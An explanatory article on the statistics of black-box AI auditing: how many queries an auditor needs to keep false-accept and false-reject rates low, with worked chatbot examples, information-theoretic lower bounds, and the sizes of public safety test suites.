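# How much black-box evidence an AI audit needs to control false accepts and false rejects

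## What is a black-box audit, and which two errors can it make?

An AI audit assesses an AI system against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or a developer's claim about the system. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees only its outputs. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, ask how little access an auditor needs, because companies guard their trade secrets and auditors have limited money and staff. Both are also reasons to limit the number of inputs. Cen and Alur suggest that a cap on queries may be appropriate, because with enough input-output pairs an outsider could in theory reconstruct the model. The auditor therefore has to judge the system on a finite record of its behaviour, and may accept a system that fails the criteria or reject one that meets them. Hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics for choosing between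 two claims on limited data, gives a minimum number of queries below which no method keeps both errors rare.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its next word. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as documentation, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) uses black-box,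 white-box and outside-the-box in the same senses, but usage varies. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) notes that some people call access white-box when the auditor sees only logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Below, black-box access means that the auditor sees only the model's outputs, so an auditor who also sees a probability for each answer has more than black-box access.

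### The audit as a choice between two hypotheses

Suppose a chatbot must not give a certain kind of advice. It is compliant if it gives such advice in at most 1% of conversations, and non-compliant if it does so in 2% or more. The auditor holds test conversations with the chatbot. Each conversation, even one with several turns, counts as one query, which consists of an input and the output that comes back. The transcript is the full record of queries and outputs, and the auditor must base the verdict on it. The violation rate is the share of queries on which the chatbot gives the forbidden advice. The highest compliant rate, here 1%, is called p0, and the lowest non-compliant rate, here 2%, is called p1.

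A violation rate is only meaningful for a specified source of conversations. The same chatbot might give forbidden advice in 0.1% of ordinary customers' chats and in 30% of chats with people who are trying to extract it. Cen and Alur call the auditor's assumptions about how the evidence arises a "model", and they point out that neither error rate is defined without one. For the chatbot, we assume that the auditor draws every conversation independently from one fixed source, that the chatbot stays the same throughout, and that the grader never makes a mistake, though any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

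The auditor now has to choose between two hypotheses, a violation rate of at most 1% and a violation rate of at least 2%. A false reject means rejecting a compliant chatbot, and a false accept means accepting a non-compliant one. Let α be the highest probability of a false reject that the auditor will allow, and β the highest probability of a false accept. A chatbot with a violation rate of 0.2% will rarely fail the audit by bad luck, but the limit α also has to hold for a chatbot at exactly 1%, the compliant rate at which a false reject is most likely.

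Factories face the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of goods. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, describes inspection plans by two defect levels, an acceptable one and a higher one that the consumer would not accept. It calls the probability of rejecting a batch at the acceptable level the "producer's risk." The term also fits a false reject in an AI audit, because the developer of a sound chatbot bears the loss. The loss from a false accept falls on the people who use an unsound chatbot.

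In the simplest audit, the auditor fixes the number of queries n and a cutoff c in advance, then rejects the chatbot if it produces more than c violations. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), a survey of ways to test randomly behaving systems by running them many times, calls this a single sampling plan. With n = 1,700 and c = 24, a chatbot with a 1% violation rate produces 17 violations on average and one with a 2% rate produces 34. Direct calculation puts both error probabilities below 5%.

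Statisticians usually speak of type I and type II errors, but what these names mean varies between papers on auditing. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, the hypothesis that stands unless the evidence overturns it. Which error counts as type I therefore depends on the author's choice of null. Cen and Alur liken this choice to a legal presumption: the burden of proof lies with the auditor if the auditor presumes compliance, and with the provider if the auditor presumes non-compliance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues presume compliance, so a type I error in their audits is a false reject. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) presume the opposite in *Noisy but Valid*, a preprint on certification with an AI system as grader. Their type I error is the certification of an unreliable model, and their α is the failure rate that a model has to stay below, not an error rate. The preprint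 *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) has two null hypotheses, one for the model and one for the auditor, with a proof that they cannot both be true. The meaning of p0 also varies. Legay and Delahaye use it for the larger of the two thresholds, because they measure how often a system does what it should. From here on, α refers to false rejects and β to false accepts, whatever letters a source uses.

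### Either error alone costs nothing to avoid

An auditor who accepts every chatbot makes no false rejects, so α = 0, but also accepts every non-compliant one, so β = 1. Rejecting every chatbot gives α = 1 and β = 0. Rejecting each chatbot at random with probability r gives α = r and β = 1 − r. These audits need no queries, and in each of them the two error rates add up to 1.

An auditor therefore needs no queries to get false accepts below 5%. Queries become necessary only when the auditor wants α and β to add up to less than 1. If an auditing firm reports a false-accept rate of 1% but no false-reject rate, it may not have queried the system at all.

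### Why there has to be a gap between 1% and 2%

The violation rates between p0 and p1 form the indifference zone. If the chatbot's true rate is 1.4%, the auditor may accept or reject it, and neither verdict counts as an error. A regulator might reasonably find this needlessly lenient and prefer a single threshold of 1%, with any higher rate non-compliant.

With a single line at 1%, an audit with a fixed number of queries cannot keep both error rates low. The probability of rejection varies continuously with the violation rate, but it would have to be at most α at 1% and at least 1 − β at every rate above 1%, however slightly above. Both conditions can hold only if 1 − β ≤ α. The two error rates then add up to at least 1, which an auditor can achieve with no queries by rejecting at random. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) makes the same argument about picking the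 best of several options from noisy samples.

For example, suppose one chatbot violates the rules in 1% of conversations and another in 1.001%. Over 1,700 conversations, their expected numbers of violations differ by 0.017, and their probabilities of rejection differ by at most 0.017, however the auditor reads the transcript. If the auditor rejects the first chatbot 5% of the time, the second is rejected at most 6.7% of the time. The second chatbot therefore passes at least 93.3% of audits, although it is non-compliant under the single-line rule.

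Hong and colleagues credit Bechhofer with the remedy, a parameter he introduced in 1954 for the smallest difference worth detecting. Legay and Delahaye use the same idea, which they call an "indifference region", and note that a smaller region requires more runs, which in an audit means more queries. The width of the region is thus a policy decision.

An auditor can do without a zone by giving up the fixed number of queries. *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) contains a test that checks the running total at ever larger sample sizes and stops once the total is far enough from what the threshold would predict. The test controls its error probability, but its two hypotheses exclude the case where the true value equals the threshold, and as the true value approaches the threshold, the expected number of queries grows past any budget. Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran into this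 problem in their experiments on benchmark datasets. They tested whether the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions exceeded a single tolerance, with no zone around it and a finite number of queries, and the audit was often inconclusive for models with gaps near the tolerance. An inconclusive result may be honest, but an auditor who has to accept or reject cannot use it.

### Three measures of how different two models look

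The number of queries an audit needs depends on how much the transcripts of a compliant model differ from those of a non-compliant one. Three quantities measure this difference. We can introduce them with two coins, a fair one and a biased one that lands heads 75% of the time.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A single head has probability 0.75 with the biased coin and 0.5 with the fair one, so it gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of bias. A tail gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Over independent tosses the ratios multiply, so two heads and a tail give 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, which is very weak evidence of bias. For the chatbot, if we compare a violation rate of exactly 2% with one of exactly 1%, each violation doubles the ratio and each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. It therefore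 takes about 68 clean conversations to cancel one violation. The formula in Legay and Delahaye shows that the ratio depends only on the number of violations and the number of queries, not on the order of the results.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when a single observation always reveals which distribution it came from. For one toss of the two coins, the event with the largest difference is "heads", and the distance is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. For two tosses it is "two heads", with probabilities 0.5625 and 0.25, so the distance rises to 0.3125, well short of double. In an audit, "the auditor rejects" is an event that depends on the transcript. The probabilities of rejecting two models therefore cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between their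 transcript distributions, whatever rule the auditor uses. For a single conversation with the chatbot, that distance is 0.01.

KL divergence, written KL(P‖Q), is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of P over Q when the data come from P, in natural logarithms. When someone tosses the biased coin, the log-ratio in favour of bias is 0.405 for a head, which comes up three times in four, and −0.693 for a tail, so it averages 0.131 per toss. Unlike total variation distance, KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so ten tosses give 1.31. It also depends on which coin produces the data. If the fair coin does, the average in favour of fairness is 0.144 per toss. The difference between the two directions can be much larger. If a two-headed coin replaces the biased one, the divergence is 0.693 per toss when the two-headed coin produces the data, but infinite when the fair coin does,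 because a single tail rules out the two-headed coin. The KL divergence from a 2% chatbot to a 1% chatbot is only about 0.0039 per conversation, so by this measure one conversation provides about 1/33 as much evidence as a toss of the biased coin.

### Lower bounds and sufficient numbers

The plan with 1,700 conversations and a cutoff of 24 proves that 1,700 conversations are enough to meet error rates of 5%, but not that an auditor needs that many. A plan with 1,571 conversations and a cutoff of 22 also keeps both errors below 5%, and another kind of method might need even fewer.

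A lower bound on the number of queries applies to every audit method, including those nobody has invented yet. With fewer queries, no method can meet the stated error rates. Testing methods one by one cannot prove this, so the proof has to start from how much the transcripts can differ. For example, an audit with no queries has an empty transcript, so α and β add up to at least 1, and any audit that does better needs at least one query. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026), a preprint, contains a more demanding example. An auditor must decide from noisy observations whether a model's response is zero, like that of its peers, or a fixed amount above zero. The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two error probabilities at a given number of queries. It holds even if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose each query, but it covers only a one-dimensional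 case with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

An auditor who mistakes a sufficient number for a lower bound will think the audit needs more evidence than it does. Mistaking a lower bound for a sufficient number is worse, I think, for anyone relying on the verdict, because the auditor may stop too early. A lower bound doesn't guarantee that any method can work with that little evidence.

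## Why does the difference between two models' outputs set a minimum number of queries?

An audit that meets its error limits must meet them for every pair of a compliant and a non-compliant model, so one pair that is hard to tell apart is enough to prove a lower bound on the number of queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint, uses this argument, which is known as Le Cam's two-point method. For the chatbot, we can compare a compliant version that gives forbidden advice in exactly 1% of conversations with a non-compliant version that gives it in exactly 2%. Suppose that everything else they write follows the same distribution. The auditor then loses no information by recording only whether each conversation contains a violation. Let P0 be the distribution of this yes-or-no record for the 1% chatbot, and P1 the distribution for the 2% chatbot.

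### The best test for a fixed number of queries

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, identifies the best test for such a pair. The auditor chooses which transcripts lead to rejection. Each transcript in that set adds its probability under the compliant model to the false-reject rate and subtracts its probability under the non-compliant model from the false-accept rate. To minimise false accepts while keeping the false-reject rate within a limit α, the auditor adds transcripts in order of their likelihood ratio, starting with those that favour non-compliance most strongly, until the false-reject rate reaches α. Any other set with the same false-reject rate replaces some high-ratio transcripts with lower-ratio ones, so it catches fewer non-compliant models. If the limit falls within a group of transcripts with the same ratio, the auditor rejects those with some fixed probability.

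For the chatbots, the ratio rises with the number of violations, so the lemma's test is to count violations and reject above a cutoff. No other way of analyzing the transcript can improve on it. With both error rates capped at 5%, the smallest such plan under the exact binomial distribution uses 1,567 conversations and a cutoff of 22. At 1,566 conversations, the false-accept rate is just over 5%. Deciding borderline counts at random would reduce the number of conversations only slightly.

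The standard normal approximation comes close to this figure:

n ≈ [ (z_α √(p0(1−p0)) + z_β √(p1(1−p1))) / (p1 − p0) ]²

Here z_α and z_β are the values that a standard normal variable exceeds with probabilities α and β, respectively. Both values are 1.645 when α and β are 5%, and the formula gives 1,552.

We already know the minimum number of queries for these two chatbots, so we can use them to check how close the lower bounds come to it. Lower bounds matter more in audits where nobody can list the possible transcripts and add up their probabilities, because the bounds require only a divergence per query.

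### The smallest possible sum of the two errors

Write α and β for the error rates that an audit actually has on this pair. The false-accept rate is 1 minus the probability of rejecting the non-compliant chatbot, so

α + β = 1 − [ P(reject the 2% chatbot) − P(reject the 1% chatbot) ].

The difference in brackets cannot exceed TV, the total variation distance between the two transcript distributions. This gives Le Cam's result that α + β is at least 1 − TV. An auditor reaches this minimum sum by rejecting whenever the transcript is more probable under the non-compliant model. For both error rates to be 5%, TV must be at least 0.9.

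Srivastava derives the same limit for an auditor who is given one of the two models by a fair coin toss, where the lowest possible probability of a wrong verdict is (1 − TV)/2. Error is also limited when the auditor reports an estimate instead of a verdict. Any estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two models' true values is off by at least half the gap between those values, so the average error is at least a quarter of the gap times (1 − TV).

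This distance is 0.01 for a single conversation, but over n conversations it grows more slowly than 0.01n. Srivastava bounds its growth with a coupling, which runs both models on shared randomness. In our example, we can arrange the randomness so that the two chatbots' records agree in 99% of conversations. They agree in all n conversations with probability 0.99ⁿ, in which case the auditor sees the same transcript from both. So 1 − TV is at least 0.99ⁿ, and the auditor needs at least 229 conversations to keep both error rates at 5%.

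This lower bound is valid, but it can be far below the number of conversations a test needs. A pair of chatbots with violation rates of 50% and 51% also has a distance of 0.01 per conversation and gets the same bound of 229, but a fixed-size test for that pair needs about 27,000 conversations. One extra violation per hundred conversations is much harder to detect when the baseline is fifty violations than when it is one.

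KL divergence measures this difference, and for n independent queries it is n times the divergence for one. For our pair, KL(P0‖P1) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) ≈ 0.00312 per query.

### Three ways from KL divergence to a number of queries

Pinsker's inequality limits total variation distance to at most √(KL/2). With Le Cam's result, it gives

n ≥ 2(1 − α − β)² / KL(P0‖P1).

To prove it, we take the event on which the two transcript distributions differ most and record only whether the transcript falls in it. Discarding the rest of the transcript cannot raise the KL divergence. This leaves two yes-or-no variables with probabilities x and y, and calculus shows that their binary relative entropy d(x‖y) is at least 2(x − y)². *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves sharper versions of this inequality and the next by the same reduction to yes-or-no variables. For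 the chatbots, with false accepts and false rejects each limited to 5%, the bound is 1.62/0.00312, or about 519 conversations.

Pinsker's bound is weak when the error limits are strict. The term (1 − α − β)² is at most 1, so for this pair the bound never exceeds 641 conversations, even if the auditor allows only one error in a billion.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality repairs this:

n ≥ ln(1/(2(α+β))) / KL(P0‖P1).

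Its proof starts from the overlap of the two transcript distributions, which is the sum of min(p, q) over all transcripts, where p and q are a transcript's probabilities under the two distributions. This overlap equals 1 − TV, the minimum of α + β. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the overlap is at least half the square of the sum of √(pq), and Jensen's inequality shows that the sum of √(pq) is at least e^(−nKL/2). Therefore α + β ≥ ½e^(−nKL), so the lower bound on n keeps growing as the error limits shrink.

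At 5% errors, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a minimum of 516 conversations, slightly fewer than Pinsker's inequality. A sharper form of Bretagnolle–Huber, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives 532. *On f-Divergences* (2018) finds that Pinsker's inequality is better than this sharper form up to a total divergence of 1.594, and worse above it. Our pair of models reaches 1.594 after about 511 conversations, which is why the figures are so close.

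A better bound keeps the binary relative entropy as it is. The auditor computes the verdict from the transcript, possibly with the help of some coin tosses. By the data-processing inequality, which states that no processing of data can increase the divergence between two hypotheses, the verdicts for the two chatbots cannot differ by more than the transcripts do. The compliant chatbot passes with probability at least 1 − α and the non-compliant one with probability at most β. It follows that

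n ≥ d(1−α‖β) / KL(P0‖P1).

Applying the same argument to rejections, with the roles of the models exchanged, gives

n ≥ d(1−β‖α) / KL(P1‖P0).

When both error rates are 5%, each numerator is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. The divergences are 0.00312 and 0.00391, so the bounds are 850 and 677 conversations. An audit has to satisfy both, so it needs at least 850. Pinsker's bound replaces 2.65 with 2(0.95 − 0.05)² = 1.62, which is why it gives 519 instead of 850.

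### Each direction of KL limits one error

A false accept happens when a non-compliant model produces a transcript that looks compliant. To make this rare, the auditor needs transcripts that a compliant model produces often and a non-compliant one almost never. KL(P0‖P1) measures how fast a compliant model's typical transcripts become improbable under the non-compliant one as queries are added, so it determines how many queries are needed to limit false accepts. Consistent with this, when β is small, d(1−α‖β) is roughly (1−α) × ln(1/β), which depends mainly on the false-accept limit. KL(P1‖P0) plays the same role for false rejects.

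Evidence that a chatbot is compliant comes mostly from clean conversations, each of which carries very little, while evidence that it is non-compliant comes from violations, each of which doubles the likelihood ratio. KL(P0‖P1) is therefore the smaller of the two divergences, and a strict limit on false accepts requires more conversations than an equally strict limit on false rejects. If the auditor allows 5% false rejects and 0.1% false accepts, the data-processing bound is 2,040 conversations. If the two limits are swapped, it is 1,626. By the normal approximation, fixed-size tests need about 3,560 conversations in the first case and 2,890 in the second.

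### Why 850 conversations are not enough

The best data-processing bound is 850 conversations, but the best fixed-size test needs 1,567. Most of this gap arises because KL divergence is an average. After 850 conversations with the 1% chatbot, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of compliance averages 2.65, or odds of about 14 to 1, but its standard deviation is about 2.0. In roughly 9% of audits, the evidence favours non-compliance by chance. A plan with 850 conversations and a cutoff of 12 violations falsely rejects about 9% of the time and falsely accepts about 13%.

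More conversations help because the average grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. At 1,567 conversations, the average has risen to 4.9 and the standard deviation only to 2.8.

The data-processing bound would be exact if all accepted transcripts favoured compliance equally strongly and all rejected transcripts opposed it equally strongly. With a fixed number of queries, some transcripts contain far more evidence than is needed for a verdict and others contain too little. An audit that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough collects less excess evidence and can come closer to the bound on average.

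### When KL divergence is infinite

A compliant chatbot that never breaks the rule is the auditing counterpart of the two-headed coin. KL(P1‖P0) is then infinite, so the bound for false rejects falls to n ≥ 0. An auditor who rejects only after seeing a violation will never reject this chatbot, regardless of the number of queries. KL(P0‖P1) remains finite, so limiting false accepts still requires a minimum number of queries.

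Two chatbots might write the same text in 99% of conversations and, in the remaining 1%, each use a phrase that the other never uses. The KL bounds in both directions then give no useful minimum, even though an auditor learns nothing about which chatbot it is querying until one of the phrases appears. The coupling argument gives a minimum of 230 conversations, and that many are enough if the auditor guesses by coin flip when neither phrase has appeared.

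Hellinger distance avoids the problem because it contains no logarithm of a ratio. For each possible output, take the square root of the product of its two probabilities, then add these up. The total, which statisticians call the Hellinger affinity, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no output in common. Squared Hellinger distance, h², is 1 minus the affinity. The affinity multiplies over independent queries, and processing the transcript into a verdict cannot reduce it. This gives

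√(α(1−β)) + √(β(1−α)) ≥ (1 − h²)ⁿ.

For the chatbots with the tell-tale phrases, the affinity is 0.99 and the bound is 83 conversations, which is well short of 230 but still useful. For the 1% and 2% chatbots, the affinity is about 0.99913 and the bound is 953, higher than the 850 from data processing with KL. The affinity is the sum of square roots in the Bretagnolle–Huber proof, which loses precision when it replaces that sum with KL.

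Each row gives a lower bound on the number of conversations needed for this pair, except the last, which gives the approximate size of the best fixed-size test.

| | Both errors 5% | Both errors 1% | Both errors 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 519 | 616 | 639 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 516 | 1,032 | 1,770 |
| Data processing with KL | 850 | 1,444 | 2,210 |
| Hellinger | 953 | 1,854 | 3,170 |
| Fixed-size test (normal approximation) | 1,552 | 3,104 | 5,478 |

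KL can be many times larger than h² when one model has a rare output that the other almost never produces, and bounds based on KL are then correspondingly weak. Part of KL comes from outputs more than four times as probable under the first distribution as under the second. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) proves that KL stays within a constant multiple of h² exactly when this part does. No output is more than twice as probable under one of our two chatbots as under the other, so their KL is only about four times h².

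### What happens as the number of queries grows

By Stein's lemma, if an auditor holds the false-reject rate fixed as n goes to infinity, the lowest possible false-accept rate falls roughly like e^(−n·KL(P0‖P1)). If the auditor fixes the false-accept rate instead, the lowest possible false-reject rate falls roughly like e^(−n·KL(P1‖P0)).

If both errors have to shrink together, the fastest rate they can share is the Chernoff information. The generalised affinity is the sum over outputs of P0^λ × P1^(1−λ), and the Chernoff information is minus the logarithm of its smallest value for λ between 0 and 1. For our pair, the Chernoff information is about 0.000874. Using λ = ½, which gives the ordinary Hellinger affinity, produces almost the same result, 0.000871.

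These results describe how fast error rates decay, and an auditor who uses them to set a budget can plan too few or too many conversations. Setting e^(−n·KL(P0‖P1)) equal to 5% gives 960 conversations, but a plan of that size with false rejects below 5% still accepts about one in five of the 2% chatbots. The Chernoff information gives about 3,430, which is enough because a cutoff at about 1.44% of conversations keeps both error rates below e^(−n × 0.000874) for every n. But it's more than twice what the auditor needs. The exponential leaves out a factor that falls roughly like 1/√n and still matters a lot at these sample sizes.

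Hoeffding's inequality, a common but cruder tool for this kind of calculation, requires far more conversations because it ignores how rare violations are. With a cutoff at 1.5%, it guarantees error rates of at most 5% only after about 60,000 conversations. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Hoeffding's inequality can be derived from a bound with binary relative entropy by applying Pinsker's inequality, and that this step loosens the bound most when the observed rates are small.

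### When one error matters more than the other

If both error limits equal δ, the audit needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/h² queries. For unequal limits, older results only place the number between ln(1/larger limit)/h² and ln(1/smaller limit)/h², up to constant factors. If an auditor allows 10% false rejects but only one false accept in a million, the upper end of that range is six times the lower end, ignoring constants. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the number up to constant factors when both limits and h² are at most 1/8.

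Suppose a compliant model never breaks a rule and another model breaks it with a small probability ε. If the auditor keeps the false-reject limit near 10% and tightens the limit β on false accepts, the number of queries grows like ln(1/β)/ε. If the auditor instead keeps β fixed and tightens the false-reject limit, the number stays near 1/ε, because the compliant model never produces a violation that would get it rejected. The formula ln(1/δ)/h² does not reflect this asymmetry.

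Pensia and colleagues solve the general problem by giving each hypothesis a weight and bounding the weighted average error. To apply this to two separate limits, the auditor puts more weight on the error with the stricter limit. The result depends on how far apart the limits are:

- If the stricter limit is no smaller than about the square of the looser one, the order is ln(1/stricter limit)/h². With a looser limit of 5%, this covers stricter limits down to about 0.26%.
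- If the looser limit is 1% or more and the stricter one is much smaller, the order is 1 divided by a tilted version of h², which uses the generalised affinity with λ away from ½. Here the lower bound comes from Fano's inequality, which compares the initial uncertainty about the hypothesis with the information that each query provides. Most of their technical work goes into showing that a test can match it.
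- If the looser limit is below 1% and the stricter one is below about its square, the problem reduces to several easier audits. The auditor runs them separately and takes a majority vote. Fano's inequality is too weak in this range, so they prove separately that a majority vote is close to the best one can do.

The constants in these results are unspecified, so an auditor cannot use them to calculate how many queries are needed. In *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025) replace the three cases with a single formula that gives a lower bound and a sufficient number four times as large. It applies when the allowed average error is at most a sixteenth of the smaller weight. Suppose a coin toss decides which chatbot the auditor faces, and the verdict may be wrong 1% of the time. Under the formula, the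 minimum is between about 1,120 and 4,490 conversations. A fixed-size test with false-accept and false-reject rates of 1% each needs about 3,100.

Pensia and colleagues show that when the weights are unequal, even an auditor who tolerates a high error rate can need more than a few queries. Suppose nine in ten of the chatbots that developers submit are compliant. An auditor who accepts them all is wrong 10% of the time. To do even slightly better, the auditor needs transcripts with strong enough evidence to overturn nine-to-one odds in favor of compliance. For some pairs of models, this takes as many queries, up to a constant factor, as cutting the error to 2.5%.

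### Audits that measure a score

Some audits give each output a numerical score, such as a toxicity rating, and compare averages. If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance for both models, the KL divergence per query is gap²/(2 × variance), where the gap is the difference between the two average scores. It is the same in both directions, so false accepts and false rejects cost the same. The data-processing bound becomes

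n ≥ 2 × variance × d(1−α‖β) / gap².

Suppose two models' average scores are 5 points apart, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. For false accept and false reject rates of 5% each, the lower bound is 85 queries, and the best fixed-size test needs 174. If the averages are only 2.5 points apart, these numbers rise to 340 and 693.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* gives a lower bound for this Gaussian case. When average responses differ by γ, with noise of variance σ² and error probability δ, an audit needs at least on the order of (σ²/γ²) × ln(1/δ) queries. Estimating the response to within about γ takes the same order, so in this setting a yes-or-no verdict does not take substantially fewer queries than a measurement. The preprint also gives an upper bound for comparing N models whose responses depend linearly on d known features, where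 on the order of d × (σ²/γ²) × ln(Nd/δ) queries per model are enough. The one-dimensional lower bound supports the dependence on noise, gap and error probability, but not the factor d.

For Gaussian scores and a small gap, an auditor who records only whether each score is above or below the midpoint needs about 57% more queries than one who records the scores themselves. Kazemi and colleagues prove a general limit on this kind of increase. If the grades sort outputs by their likelihood ratio, two grades are enough to keep the increase to a factor of order ln n, where n is the number of queries needed with full outputs. With roughly ln n grades, the increase is at most a constant factor. These limits hold for two known models that aren't too far apart, but they aren't guaranteed for a pass mark chosen on other grounds.

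### Small gaps cost more than strict error limits

For two violation rates close to a common value p, the KL divergence is approximately gap²/(2p(1−p)), where the gap is the difference between the rates. The number of queries needed therefore grows as the inverse square of the gap. If false accepts and false rejects are each limited to 5%, telling a 1% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,550 conversations, and telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 112,000.

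The same pattern appears in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on when an AI agent should adopt a new behaviour recommended by its world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will lead to. The agent must adopt the behaviour with probability at least 1−δ if its true advantage is a fixed multiple of γ, and with probability at most δ if it has a disadvantage of the same size. For γ up to 1/4, *Dual-Frontier* derives a minimum of d(1−δ‖δ)/(16γ²) samples. With δ at 5%, that is 17 samples for γ = 0.1 and 1,657 for γ = 0.01.

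The inverse-square rule assumes that the noise stays about the same while the gap shrinks, but if both violation rates fall together, the noise falls too. Telling a 0.1% violation rate from a 0.2% rate takes about 15,700 conversations, ten times as many as telling 1% from 2%. Because the gap is ten times smaller, the inverse-square rule would predict a hundred times as many.

The minimum number of queries depends on the error limits only through their logarithm. For the 1% and 2% chatbots, cutting both errors from 1% to 0.1% adds about 2,400 conversations, and each further tenfold cut adds a similar number. With 5,500 conversations, an auditor could reduce both error rates from 5% to 0.1%. Keeping the errors at 5% and halving the indifference zone, so that 1.5% already counts as non-compliant, would take almost the same number.

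## How many tests does it take to show that a failure is rare?

Some violations, such as helping a user build a weapon, are so serious that a regulator wants assurance that the model almost never commits them. To check this, an auditor usually sends the model n queries and accepts it only if no output breaks the rule. A transcript without violations is called a zero-failure record.

A non-compliant model with violation rate p1 gives an acceptable output with probability 1 − p1, so it passes this audit with probability (1 − p1)ⁿ. That probability is at most β when

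n ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − p1)).

With β at 5%, the auditor needs 299 queries to rule out a violation rate of 1% and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many queries.

The denominator is a KL divergence. If the compliant model never breaks the rule, every query gives the same result and multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1/(1 − p1), so KL(P0‖P1) = −ln(1 − p1). The numerator is d(1−α‖β) with α = 0, so the formula is also the data-processing bound for this pair of models. The lower bound equals the sufficient number because a model that never breaks the rule always produces the same record. An auditor who rejects one such model in twenty at random would need only six fewer than the 299 queries.

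### The upper limit from a zero-failure record

The same formula works in reverse. After n queries without a violation, the auditor can rule out every rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the one-sided 95% limit from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for proportions. For large n, this limit is close to 3/n because ln 20 is almost 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983.

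*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a preprint on AI evaluation, reports that its method produced no false positives on 20 test components. It gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false positive rate instead of claiming a rate of zero. With 54 clean results, the limit falls to 5.4%.

Even when the upper limit on a model's failure rate is low, the model can commit many violations once it is widely used. The preprint *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries in deployment. If a model is tested on 520 queries and never fails, the upper limit is 0.57%. At that rate, a chatbot would commit about 5,700 violations in a million conversations.

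### Good models also fail zero-tolerance audits

Suppose a regulator accepts a violation rate of 0.1% and wants to reject models that violate the rule 1% of the time or more. The 299-query audit limits false accepts to 5%. But a model with a rate of exactly 0.1% violates the rule at least once in 299 queries with probability 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹, so the audit rejects it about 26% of the time.

More queries make false rejects more likely. With 2,995 queries, the same compliant model fails 95% of the time. To pass the 299-query audit 95% of the time, a model needs a violation rate below about 0.017%, roughly 1/58 of the rate the audit is meant to rule out. Developers of sound models may therefore find that passing depends largely on chance.

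The auditor can fix this by allowing a few violations. Suppose the auditor runs 628 queries and accepts a model with at most two violations. The false-accept rate for a model that violates on 1% of queries is then just under 5%, and the false-reject rate for one that violates on 0.1% is 2.6%. No plan with a violation cutoff and a smaller fixed number of queries keeps both rates below 5%. Controlling both errors therefore takes about twice as many queries as controlling false accepts alone.

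The number of queries needed rises much faster when compliant models break the rule nearly as often as non-compliant ones. With both error limits at 5%, an audit needs 299 queries to distinguish a violation rate of 0% from 1%, 1,567 to distinguish 1% from 2%, and about 10,200 to distinguish 10% from 11%. If compliant models never break the rule, a single violation shows that a model is non-compliant, so the number of queries grows only as 1/p1, where p1 is the non-compliant model's violation rate, rather than as the inverse square of the gap between the two rates.

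Comparing two models is harder still, because the auditor knows neither failure rate in advance. In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% chance of reporting an improvement where there is none.

### Are existing safety benchmarks large enough?

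Kaur applied the zero-failure rule to eight public test suites. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each suite and an assumed violation rate. The table shows how often a model with a given rate would complete three of the suites without a violation. Two are collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and AdvBench (520 prompts), and the third is the largest suite Kaur reviewed (2,100 prompts).

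| Violation rate | Queries for 5% false accepts | Passes 313 prompts | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 4.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

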